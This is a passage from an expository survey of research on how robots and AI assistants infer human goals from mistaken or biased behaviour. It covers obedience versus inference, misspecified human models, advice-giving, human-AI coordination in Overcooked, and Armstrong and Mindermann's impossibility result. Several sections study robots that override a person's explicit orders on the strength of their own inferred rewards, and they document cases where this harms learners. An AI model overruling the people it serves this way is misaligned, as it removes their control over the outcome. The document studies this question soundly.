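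The robot also has to see a person's choice before it can copy it. Someone who smells that the milk is off will leave it out of their coffee, but a robot that makes the coffee before they come downstairs can't see that choice, so it will add the milk however well it knows their tastes.

### When obeying beats inferring

Milli and colleagues simulated a person who orders a robot to take one of ten actions in each round. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of ten features, and only the person knows the weights. The robot estimates the weights from the orders so far, then takes the action with the highest estimated reward, even if the person ordered a different one.

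If the estimate converges to the true weights, the robot eventually obeys only optimal orders. Its advantage over an obedient robot then approaches the full loss that the person's errors would have caused. This advantage can therefore be greatest with people who make many errors, but the robot learns more slowly from them because their orders are weaker evidence.

The theoretically optimal robot combines the orders with a prior. A simpler robot ignores the prior and uses the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, the weights that make the observed orders most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that, with a suitable limit on the size of the weights, this robot obeys a first order whenever some set of weights would make the ordered action the best one. A drinks machine that worked this way would serve tea to every new customer who asked for it.

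The simpler robot also makes the same choices if it has the wrong β, because the error only rescales the estimated weights. But the wrong β can lead the optimal robot to make worse choices, since β determines how much it trusts the orders over its prior. If customers press the right button 95 per cent of the time, a machine that assumes 80 per cent will still serve coffee on every first order. It will be right 90 per cent of the time, whereas obeying would be right 95 per cent of the time.

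Leaving out something the person cares about is more serious, and can make the robot worse than an obedient one. Suppose a robot assumes that people's enjoyment of curry either rises or falls steadily with spiciness. Under that assumption, medium can never be better than both mild and hot, so the robot has no reason to serve it, however often someone orders it.

In the simulations, robots with extra, irrelevant features still reached the full advantage eventually and were more obedient along the way. More features give the robot more ways to explain an order as the best choice. With a single feature, only the actions with the most or least of it can be best, so the robot would overrule eight of the ten possible first orders. With ten features, each order is best under some set of weights. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

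They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds and checks what percentage of those orders it would have obeyed if each had been the only one it had seen. If the percentage is well below 100, its model is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and just as well when they weren't. But when there are ten actions and the model has nine of the ten features, some set of weights can still justify any first order, so the test doesn't detect the missing feature.

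### Treating a bias as noise

The simulated people in that study made random errors. A robot can make worse mistakes with someone whose errors are systematic. In the kitchen example, the robot might know that the person has a sweet tooth but not whether a good dinner is worth 4 to them or only 1. Biscuits are worth 2, and one dinner in four still burns, so cooking is worth 3 or 0.75. A short-sighted person eats the biscuits in both cases, so the robot can't learn the value of dinner from their behaviour.

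A robot that uses the noisily rational model with β = 1 predicts that the person will choose biscuits 27 per cent of the time if dinner is worth 4, and 78 per cent of the time if it is worth 1. If the robot starts with even odds, five evenings of biscuits raise its probability that the person cares little about dinner to 99.5 per cent, and more evenings of biscuits raise it further. If the two goals are in fact equally common, the robot's average log loss after five evenings is about 2.7 nats, compared with 0.69 for a robot that ignored the behaviour.

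Chan and colleagues found the same problem in *Human irrationality*, in both random decision problems and a driving task. The choice of model mattered far more than which bias the person had. In their grid example, someone who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward because they don't see the larger one further away. A robot that assumes the person is noisily rational concludes that the nearer reward can't be much smaller.

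Knowing only the type of bias was often enough to avoid most of the damage. In the kitchen, a robot that knows the person is short-sighted can stay undecided even if it doesn't know whether they think ten or twenty minutes ahead. In many of the simulations, a robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that used the noisily rational model. Even confusing a fixed planning horizon with a steep discount on later rewards, which are both kinds of short-sightedness, was significantly better than treating the person as noisy.

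These comparisons measure the accuracy of the robot's beliefs using log loss, which penalizes confident errors heavily. They don't measure how much reward a person would lose by accepting the robot's help.

### Learners mistaken for experts

The assistive bandit provides that measure. Chan and colleagues trained a robot to help someone who already knows the best arm but occasionally picks the wrong one, then paired it with people who were still learning. The last column of the table gives the log density that an observer with the same mistaken model assigned to the true odds after five choices. An observer who ignored the choices would score 0.

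| How the simulated person learns | Reward gained with the right model | Reward gained with the mistaken model | Accuracy of the mistaken model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with occasional random picks (ε-greedy) | 2.13 | −3.95 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3.75 | −1.97 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.60 | −0.19 | −0.23 |
| Noisy preference for arms that might turn out well | 2.43 | 1.28 | −0.30 |
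| Close to the best possible learner | −0.71 | −1.50 | 0.20 |

The ε-greedy learner lost 3.95 over 50 rounds, in a game where always pulling the best arm would earn about 40. The learner would have been much better off if the robot had carried out their requests.

A simpler case suggests why. Suppose someone knows that Assam is good half the time and has never tried Ceylon, which is good 80 per cent of the time. Their first cup of Ceylon is bad, so they ask for Assam. A robot that assumes they already know both teas, and serves whichever they have requested most, will soon serve only Assam. If it breaks ties in favour of the latest request, it will do this after just one bad cup of Ceylon. Chan and colleagues prove that a team like this can keep losing reward at a steady rate forever.

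Without the robot, a learner who never experiments would also have got stuck on Assam. But an ε-greedy learner sometimes picks at random, so they would eventually have tried Ceylon again. A robot that treats those random picks as mistakes replaces them with Assam, which removes the chance to correct a bad first impression. This probably accounts for a large part of the 3.95.

The last column shows that inaccurate beliefs don't always lead to bad help. The observer's beliefs were least accurate for the learner with a noisy preference for promising arms, yet this was the only learner who gained from the mistaken robot. A robot helps by choosing good arms, which it can sometimes do even with a poor estimate of the odds.

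A robot can also know that the person is learning but be wrong about how they learn. Every such robot that Chan and colleagues tried left the ε-greedy learner worse off, with losses from 0.11 to 2.20. But the robot trained for ε-greedy learners helped all the other learners except the near-perfect one. So if a designer doesn't know how somebody learns, some wrong guesses are much safer than others, though these results cover only a few simulated strategies.

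### Advice that people follow only sometimes

A robot that only gives advice can do harm even when it has the best plan. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give an example that we can picture as a walk. At the first fork, the left path leads to a viewpoint worth 0.5. The right path leads to a second fork, where going right reaches a summit worth 1 and going left ends in a swamp worth −1.

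The best plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced walker goes left at the first fork, and would choose at random at the second. Alone, they earn 0.5. Now an adviser recommends going right at both forks, and the walker follows each recommendation with probability α. With probability 1 − α they ignore the first one and reach the viewpoint. With probability α they reach the second fork, where they follow the advice with probability α and otherwise choose at random, which is worth 0 on average. Their expected reward is

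(1 − α) × 0.5 + α × (α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0) = (1 − α)/2 + α²

This is below 0.5 whenever α is between 0 and ½.

| Chance of following each recommendation | Walker alone | Always advised to go right | Advice adapted to the walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The harm comes from advice that the walker follows once and then abandons. Adapted advice avoids this by recommending the viewpoint to anyone who is unlikely to follow the whole plan. Dieckow and Murena prove that if the adviser knows a person's own policy and how often they accept advice, the best adapted advice never leaves that person worse off than no advice would.

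An adviser usually has to estimate both. In simulations on a grid, performance dropped most when the adviser greatly overestimated how often people would listen. An adviser that learned about the person from each move did as well as one that knew them from the start, at least when the chance of the person accepting its advice was 0.3 or lower. When people listened less and less and the adviser could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for the moments that mattered most. Dieckow and Murena have not yet tested any of this on people.

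### Partners who don't play optimally

In shared tasks, the robot often has to act before it knows what the person will do, so it needs to predict the person's choice instead of copying it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which the robot moves first. Going left earns the pair 8 if the person then makes the best move and 1 otherwise. Suppose going right earns 7 or 3 in the same two cases.

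A robot that expects perfect play goes left. But if the person makes the best move with probability p, going left is worth 1 + 7p and going right is worth 3 + 4p, so left is better only when p is above two thirds. In a competitive game, where one player's loss is the other's gain, the robot could safely expect perfect play because its opponent's mistakes would only help it. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is why programs trained against copies of themselves beat human experts at games such as Go but may make poor teammates.

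They tested the idea in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver the soup. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people and trained two models to imitate the players. One model was a robot cook's practice partner, and the other stood in for a real person in the tests.

Robots trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies but far worse with the simulated person, where they struggled to match even a robot that just imitated people. The robot trained with the human model did better than both. Imitating people could therefore work better than optimising for the wrong partner, but optimising for a roughly humanlike partner worked better still.

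Step-by-step planning was more fragile. A planner with exact predictions of the simulated person's actions performed well, but one that used the practice model got stuck in loops. A model accurate enough to train one kind of robot may therefore be too inaccurate for another.

Next, 60 people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of robot. The robot trained with the human model earned significantly more overall than the other two types. It did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better alternative in the other two. In some cases, the person and robot outscored pairs of people.

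The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues think this is because real people adapted to the robots' habits, which the simulated person couldn't do. In one kitchen, robots trained with copies of themselves would move in only one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. In another, they used only one of two pots and waited for soup there while the person filled the other.

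A robot's training partners may also need humanlike preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. The robot had trained with partners who followed different conventions but all made onion soup. It ignored the player's preference and added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. The paper proposes training with partners who have various preferences too, even preferences that lower the official score.

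*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) warns that robots trained with a simulated person can learn to exploit the simulation. High scores in simulation may therefore be a poor guide to performance with real people, which makes Carroll and colleagues' user study more convincing than their simulations. Carroll and colleagues also suggested that training one robot for many kitchens might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating, which could reduce the need for human data. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied kitchens with varied partners.

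### How accurate the model has to be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred goal. This matters because no model of a person will be perfect. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 when the model gives the person's true choice probabilities and grows as the two move further apart.

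The negative result applies to continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. Suppose the robot sees a driver turn the wheel by exactly 4.1, 7.8 and 12.3 degrees. The driver's true policy could match the robot's model almost everywhere but, under one particular reward function, have extremely narrow spikes in probability at those three angles. The spikes hardly change how the driver behaves, so D is tiny. But a maximum-likelihood estimate depends only on the probabilities of the angles the robot saw. A robot that knew about the spikes would choose that reward function, while a robot that didn't could choose a completely different one.

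Hong and colleagues show that such a policy exists for any model, any set of observations and any positive limit on D. The squared error in the inferred reward weights can exceed half its maximum possible value. However, the example needs a person whose quirks appear in exactly the actions the robot happened to see, which is very unlikely in practice.

Their positive result excludes such spikes. It requires the logarithm of each choice probability to curve downwards as the reward weights change, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a weight increases can't become attractive again as the weight increases further. If θ* is the true set of weights and θ̃ the robot's estimate, then

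average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average of D

The average on the right covers only the states the person visits, so errors about other states don't count. Halving the model's error also halves the limit on the squared error.

This is more reassuring when c is larger. Take a noisily rational person with β = 1 who chooses between two actions. If the gap in reward between them is never more than 1, c is about 0.20, and a D of 0.01 limits the typical error in the gap to about 0.3. If the gap can be as large as 3, c falls to 0.045 and the limit rises to about 0.7, because when a person almost always chooses the same action, their choices reveal little about the size of the gap.

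For particular biases, the limits are looser. Hong and colleagues prove that if the person discounts the future by γ* and the robot assumes γ̃, D is at most

2 |A| R |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R the largest reward. With four actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this gives 40, which is too large to be of practical use. The formula shows that the error shrinks as the robot's assumption improves, but not that it is small.

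The experiments were more encouraging. In three small grids and in *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model produced small errors in the inferred goal. This held for simulated people who misjudged how the world worked, were short-sighted, or were still learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing *Lunar Lander*. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot had to infer where the landing pad was, and its estimates steadily improved as the researchers moved its model of the players from near-perfect flying towards a policy that imitated them. But this is a favourable test, because each change moved the model directly towards the target policy. Improving one part of a model can still make the inferred goal less accurate, as Milli and Dragan's small example of an ambiguous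 move showed.

The theorem also assumes enough of the right evidence to identify the goal, and it bounds only the error in the reward weights. Hong and colleagues note that a small error in the weights can cause a large loss of reward in a new environment.

### Do language models expect people to be rational?

Designers increasingly build assistants on large language models, which learn about people mostly from text. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested five of these models on 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles. It compared the models' predictions of what people would choose with their actual choices and with the option that had the higher expected value.

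When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with expected value, compared with only 0.48 for the actual choices. The predictions and the actual choices correlated at 0.61. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier and less rational, but not consistently better. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

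Liu and colleagues also gave the models 47 examples of someone's choices and asked what that person preferred. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.97 with people's answers to the same questions. People also tend to interpret one another as rational, though they often don't act rationally. A language model can therefore seem to understand people well because it makes the same inferences as a human observer, yet predict their behaviour poorly.

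Later models made a similar mistake in a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and in one common version, the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everybody reasoned perfectly and expected others to do the same, they would all pick 0. But if the average is 36, the winning number is 24, and a player who picks 5 has guessed too low by expecting the others to reason further than they did. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes a study in which language models often lost this way, whether they were told that their opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models tested.

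Developers have since released much stronger models, so these studies don't establish what current ones expect of people. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested how 12 models, including GPT 5.4, themselves choose between a standard product and a more expensive one. Describing the purchase as a treat rather than a practical purchase made the average model more than twice as likely to pick the expensive product. People's choices shift in the same direction, but theory and evidence suggest that people also become less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and description analysed showed both changes. A designer who used such a model as a stand-in for a person might predict the person's choice correctly in a familiar shop but get it wrong after a change in price.

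## Why behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from preferences

Many of the robots in the last section did harm because they had the wrong model of the person they were helping. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a robot can't find the right model just by watching someone, however long it watches. Unless the robot starts with an assumption about how the person plans or what they want, every goal remains possible.

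### Three explanations for the same biscuits

Suppose someone eats the biscuits every evening and never cooks. Each row of the table gives a planner and a reward function that together predict this perfectly.

| How the person chooses | Value of biscuits | Value of cooking | What the robot should provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | 4 | 3 | Biscuits |
| Picks the worst option | −4 | −3 | Dinner |
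| Picks the best option for the next ten minutes | 2 | 3 | Dinner |

The first two people have opposite goals and opposite planners. The two reversals cancel out, so these people always act alike.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where p is the planner and R the reward function. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.
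- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be a planner that returns π for every reward function. In the kitchen example, this planner is someone who eats biscuits purely out of habit, which is as consistent with hating biscuits as with loving them. The second part follows from the definition of a planner being able to produce a policy.

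The theorem assumes that the robot knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. A robot can often distinguish between a rational person's possible goals by watching that person in several environments. But if it knows nothing about the planner, it can extend any of its earlier explanations to fit whatever the person does in a new environment.

The robot also has no policy that is safe under every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that every policy has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function. If biscuits and dinner can each be worth anything from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A robot that always serves biscuits has this regret when biscuits are worth −1 and dinner is worth 1. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst case to 1, and no policy can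 reduce it further. The theorem doesn't show how likely the worst case is.

### A hand of poker

Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example of opposite goals behind the same choice that is more realistic than the second row of the table, since people rarely choose the worst option on purpose. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which beats almost any hand he could hold, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand.

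We could watch Alice in other games, such as one where she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we would already be assuming a great deal about how people behave. Looking inside her head might help. If Alice were a computer program that estimated her chance of winning and called when it was above one half, we would conclude that she wanted money. But we would have to know that the number represented her chance of winning, and nothing in a brain is labelled with what it represents.

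Even knowing exactly how an agent works may not reveal its goal. The forum post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that presses one button until someone else flips a switch, and then presses another button. Flipping the switch could be like performing coercive brain surgery on the agent, freeing it from annoying social obligations, or changing which button it enjoys pressing. One reader objected that a pen with a retractable tip works much the same way, and that the sensible conclusion is that pens have no goals. The post's author replied that many human values are like the agent's, because people are swayed by things that may or may not be relevant to what they value.

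### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest of several theories that fit the same data, as scientists usually do, doesn't solve the robot's problem. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

Take the shortest program that describes any planner and reward function compatible with a person's behaviour. With a few extra instructions, the program can apply the planner to the reward function and produce the person's policy. With a few more, it can turn that policy into any of three degenerate explanations:

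- The planner follows the policy whatever the goal, and every reward is zero.
- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- The planner and the reward function are the reverse of those in the second explanation.

If the original program is a million bits long and the extra instructions add a hundred, each degenerate explanation is at most 1,000,100 bits long, so these explanations are always among the simplest. Reversing a sensible planner and its reward function also takes only a few instructions, so a goal and its opposite are about equally simple.

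Both results depend on the programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Even then, if a robot halves its prior for every extra bit, an explanation ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely. The robot might therefore favour a sensible goal over its opposite because of the language rather than any evidence about the person.

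Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting the program's running time doesn't rule out the first degenerate explanation, because its planner runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because each degenerate explanation makes one of the two extremely simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, so choosing any particular way to separate mistakes from preferences seems to need information that isn't in the policy.

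The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Any complete description of someone's behaviour will be long, and a sensible planner and reward function might be the shortest way to write it. Even if it is, the degenerate explanations would be only a few instructions longer, so the rest of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture.

### Normative assumptions

To choose between explanations that fit equally well, the robot needs *normative assumptions*. These are assumptions about the person's planner or reward function that can't come from observation alone. The robot needs them to work out how likely a policy is under a given goal:

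P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

The robot can't calculate this without P(p), its prior for each planner. In the table, the rational person and the short-sighted person are both certain to eat the biscuits. If the designer initially considers the short-sighted explanation nine times as likely as the rational one, the robot will still have the same odds after observing a thousand evenings.

*Normative assumptions*, another forum post, discusses where such assumptions might come from. One possible source is people's own statements of regret, such as "I shouldn't have done that." But people sometimes lie or misjudge themselves, and asking others to identify the lies only adds more fallible judgments.

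Logic is another possible source. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C. But a person who wants cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch isn't being inconsistent, because the time of day matters. So we also need to decide which differences between situations are irrelevant.

The post illustrates this with three versions of a sale. In the first, people offer more for a product after hearing a high random number than after hearing a low one. In the second, they offer more if the seller compliments them than if he or she insults them. The third is the same as the second, but the exchange is broadcast to the world. The author considers the first difference a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between. Offers change in all three, but we think random numbers shouldn't affect what a product is worth to someone, while public humiliation might matter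 to them. A reader added that even someone who keeps paying to trade in a circle could be rational if they enjoy trading.

Economists face a similar problem even when they assume that people are rational. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, give the extreme example of someone who always chooses cake over a painful death, but would be happiest if death were imposed on them without a choice. No choice they make could reveal this, so we rely on common sense to reject the idea.

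Kőszegi and Rabin also show that assuming only that a person likes money can be enough to identify a mistake. A woman has seen a fair coin land heads three times and can choose between two bets on the next flip. One pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, and the other pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. The first is better because it has the same chance of paying $120 and its other prize is larger, but she chooses the second. After three tails she makes the opposite mistake, and if she hasn't seen any flips, she chooses correctly.

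If we assume that the coin doesn't affect how much she values money, she must believe that tails is due after a run of heads, which is the gambler's fallacy. Now suppose that, after three heads, she prefers four apples for heads and four oranges for tails to five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. She is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges if the coin lands on tails, the side she expects, so we can infer that she prefers oranges.

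In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), the same economists consider the alternative that such a person enjoys betting on a change. This would explain the money bets just as well, but her choices of fruit would then reveal nothing about which fruit she likes. An observer can therefore infer her taste in fruit from those choices only by assuming that she is making a mistake.

### How much people agree about mistakes

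Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that the robot knows nothing about the planner, but people usually know a good deal about one another. In Alanqary and colleagues' maze and spelling experiments, observers could infer goals from mistaken behaviour and seemed to distinguish confused goals, bad plans and unintended moves.

The forum post *Is my result wrong* argues that people can tell others' mistakes from their preferences because evolution has given them similar "empathy modules", which lead them to similar conclusions about what others want. The theorem still holds, because these modules supply the assumptions it shows to be necessary. The modules work best in familiar situations and vary somewhat between cultures. For example, Americans tend to explain an action by the person's character, while Indians give more weight to the circumstances.

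A robot has no such modules unless a designer supplies them, and designers often do this without noticing. Programmers who train a clickbait detector have to decide which articles people will click on but don't want to read. These decisions give the program the programmers' own judgments about other people's preferences, even if they think they are only preparing data.

A reader of the post objected that the same reasoning would prove that computers have no files, since we could simulate every transistor without mentioning files. A rough definition of a file is still useful, and a rough definition of values might be too. For example, a person's values could be whatever their actions serve better than most other possible actions would. This definition would rule out the person who always picks the worst option, but it is also a normative assumption, although a mild one. Armstrong (2019) argues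 in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that attributing preferences to someone is always an interpretation we choose for some purpose. A robot can work with either view, as long as people agree on enough of the interpretation.

Experiments on gambling give conflicting evidence of how much people's choices agree with the rules they accept. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people whether they wanted certain rules to make choices for them. One rule gave A rather than C to anyone who chose A over B and B over C. About 85 per cent accepted the standard rules, compared with 10 per cent for deliberately absurd ones. Participants then saw where their own choices of gambles had broken a rule they had accepted. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of these cases, gave up the rule in 13 per cent, and left the contradiction in place in just over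 a third.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd rules had made the standard ones look better, so they left the absurd ones out. They also used gambles in which breaking a rule might spare people some regret. About 70 per cent of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional, and the rest were mistakes.

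A choice between two gambles shows why it is difficult to tell mistakes from preferences. The first gamble has a 20 per cent chance of paying €30 and a 42 per cent chance of paying €9. The second has the same chance of €30 but only a 38 per cent chance of €9, so it seems worse. However, one time in five, the first gamble pays nothing when the second would have paid €30. In a 1992 experiment with smaller prizes, 42 per cent of 90 people chose the second gamble. Those who did may have misjudged the odds, or they may have wanted to avoid finding out that they had missed the top prize.

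Both experiments also rely on the normative assumption that people's choices after reflection show what they want better than their first choices do.

### A biased investor and an unbiased one

Knowing a lot about the planner may still not be enough to separate mistakes from preferences. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study people who repeatedly choose between options that either succeed or fail. The observer sees their choices but none of the results. It knows how they learn, but not how often each option succeeds or whether they perceive the results accurately.

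Suppose an investor chooses between advisers whose share tips turn out right or wrong. With probability u, the investor recognises a right tip as right, and with probability v, they mistake a wrong tip for a right one. If an adviser is really right with probability μ, the investor sees them as right with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, an adviser who is right 20 per cent of the time seems to the biased investor to be right 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 27 per cent of the time. Suppose an unbiased investor has an adviser who really is right 27 per cent of the time, and other advisers matched in the same way. If both investors start with the same beliefs and learn by the same rule, they are equally likely to see any given sequence of results, and so equally likely to make any given sequence of choices. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the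 choices can only guess which investor is biased.

A robot should warn the biased investor and leave the unbiased one alone, but the two may act identically. With u = 0.30 and v = 0.80, an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time seems to the biased investor to be right only 40 per cent of the time, while one who is right 20 per cent of the time seems to be right 70 per cent of the time. The biased investor will therefore come to prefer the worse adviser, and will act exactly like an unbiased investor who has correctly found the better one.

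Biechy and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. Given histories of up to 800 choices, several classifiers identified the biased users with an accuracy of 0.500 ± 0.003, no better than chance. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, did no better. The simulated users satisfied the theorem's assumptions exactly, so these results check the mathematics but don't show how real people behave. An observer who could also see the outcomes of the choices could tell the two kinds of user apart.

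### A learner who never recovers

In that example, the investor's bias doesn't depend on what they already believe. People with *confirmation bias* are more likely to dismiss bad news about an option they already favour. Biechy and colleagues prove that they may stay with a worse option forever.

Suppose an investor initially expects an adviser to be right two thirds of the time. After n tips that all seemed right, they expect a success rate of (2 + n) / (3 + n), which leaves a doubt of 1 / (3 + n). In one version of the model, the chance that they recognise a wrong tip as wrong is the square of this doubt. That chance is 1/9 for the first tip, 1/16 for the second and 1/25 for the third. It shrinks so quickly that, even if every tip is wrong, an investor who stays with the adviser has a two-thirds chance of never noticing.

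As the investor becomes more confident, they also try other advisers less often. Unless they began by thinking that another adviser might be nearly perfect, there is a positive probability that they will never try one, so their expected regret grows in proportion to the number of tips.

In a simulation with four options, 46 per cent of biased users got stuck on an option that succeeded half the time, although another succeeded 80 per cent of the time. After 1,000 rounds, biased users had 17 times as much regret as unbiased ones. They had started with a high opinion of the 50 per cent option and a low opinion of the others, so these figures don't show how often real people would get stuck.

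The trap is also a problem for a robot that treats a learner's settled choice as their favourite, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method does. That method assumes the learner's average regret eventually falls to zero, but it doesn't if the learner is stuck.

Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching. Their proof that the two investors are indistinguishable requires a fixed distortion, which can be imitated by changing each option's success rate once. With confirmation bias, the distortion grows as the person becomes more confident, so the order and timing of their choices might reveal it. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer who can interfere with the results can detect confirmation bias if it is strong enough.

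### What it is worth to know the bias

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person can reveal more about their goal than a rational one. This finding is compatible with these limits because the robot in their main tests already knew the person's bias. In the original kitchen example, a robot that knows the person is short-sighted learns their goal in one evening, because such a person eats the biscuits only if they have a sweet tooth.

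Suppose the robot thinks the person might instead do the opposite and pick the worst option for the next ten minutes. Such a person eats the biscuits only if they dislike sweets. If both goals are equally likely at first, the less sure the robot is about how the person chooses, the less it learns about their goal from one evening.

| Robot's confidence that the person is short-sighted | Information about the goal from one evening |
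|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 70% | 0.12 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |

Watching for more evenings won't help the robot tell these kinds of people apart, because each kind makes the same choice every time. If the robot is 90 per cent confident that the person is short-sighted and sees them eat the biscuits, it will be 90 per cent sure that they have a sweet tooth, and will stay at 90 per cent however long it watches. To do better, it needs another source of information about how the person plans. For example, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using the person's behaviour on tasks where their rewards are already known.

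## How a robot can tell an informative deviation from a mistake

A garden robot follows its new owner from the gate to the house. The straight path is the shortest, but the owner detours past the greenhouse. They may want the robot to include the greenhouse in its rounds, or they may have been distracted. Until the robot knows why the owner made the detour, it can't tell what the detour implies about their goal. The easiest way to start is to compare how well each explanation predicts the owner's route.

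### Comparing explanations

Suppose someone whose mind is wandering makes the detour 12 per cent of the time, and someone who is teaching makes it 80 per cent of the time. Before the walk, the robot gives teaching a probability of 0.2. After one detour, Bayes' rule gives

P(teaching | detour) = 0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.12) ≈ 0.63

A second detour raises the probability of teaching to 0.92. Each detour multiplies the odds of teaching by 0.8 / 0.12, or about 6.7. If the robot had started with a probability of 0.05, two detours would have raised that probability to 0.70.

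The calculation assumes that lapses of attention are independent. If the owner is distracted all morning, two detours that morning are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

It also leaves out systematic biases, which repeat as teaching does. For example, a fence may once have blocked the straight path, and the owner still takes the detour out of habit. Suppose habit also produces the detour 80 per cent of the time, and the robot starts with probabilities of 0.2 for teaching, 0.2 for habit and 0.6 for a wandering mind.

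| What the robot has seen | Teaching | Habit | Wandering mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| One detour | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Two detours | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Two detours, then one straight walk with nobody watching | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Two detours, then two straight walks with nobody watching | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Repeated detours rule out distraction, but however many the robot sees, the probability it assigns to teaching never exceeds one half. The last two rows show a different test, in which the owner thinks nobody is watching. An owner who makes the detour to teach then has no reason to, and does so only 12 per cent of the time, while an owner who makes it out of habit still does so 80 per cent of the time.

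The coloured-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues supports this test, since people who were demonstrating the task moved differently from people who were only doing it. But each person did only one or the other, so the experiment doesn't show how much one person's movements change without an audience.

A robot that watches people who think they are alone is spying on them, and many owners would object. The robot could instead add the greenhouse to its rounds and see whether the owner still makes the detour. An owner who was teaching the robot to go there can now stop, while one acting out of habit will continue. This works only if the robot has guessed the lesson correctly. If the owner was trying to point out the hose behind the greenhouse, they will keep making the detour even though it isn't a habit.

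Neither test distinguishes a habit from a liking for the greenhouse, because someone who enjoys looking at the tomatoes will also walk that way alone. The robot can't tell which it is from behaviour without an assumption about how the person plans.

### Measuring how noisy a person is

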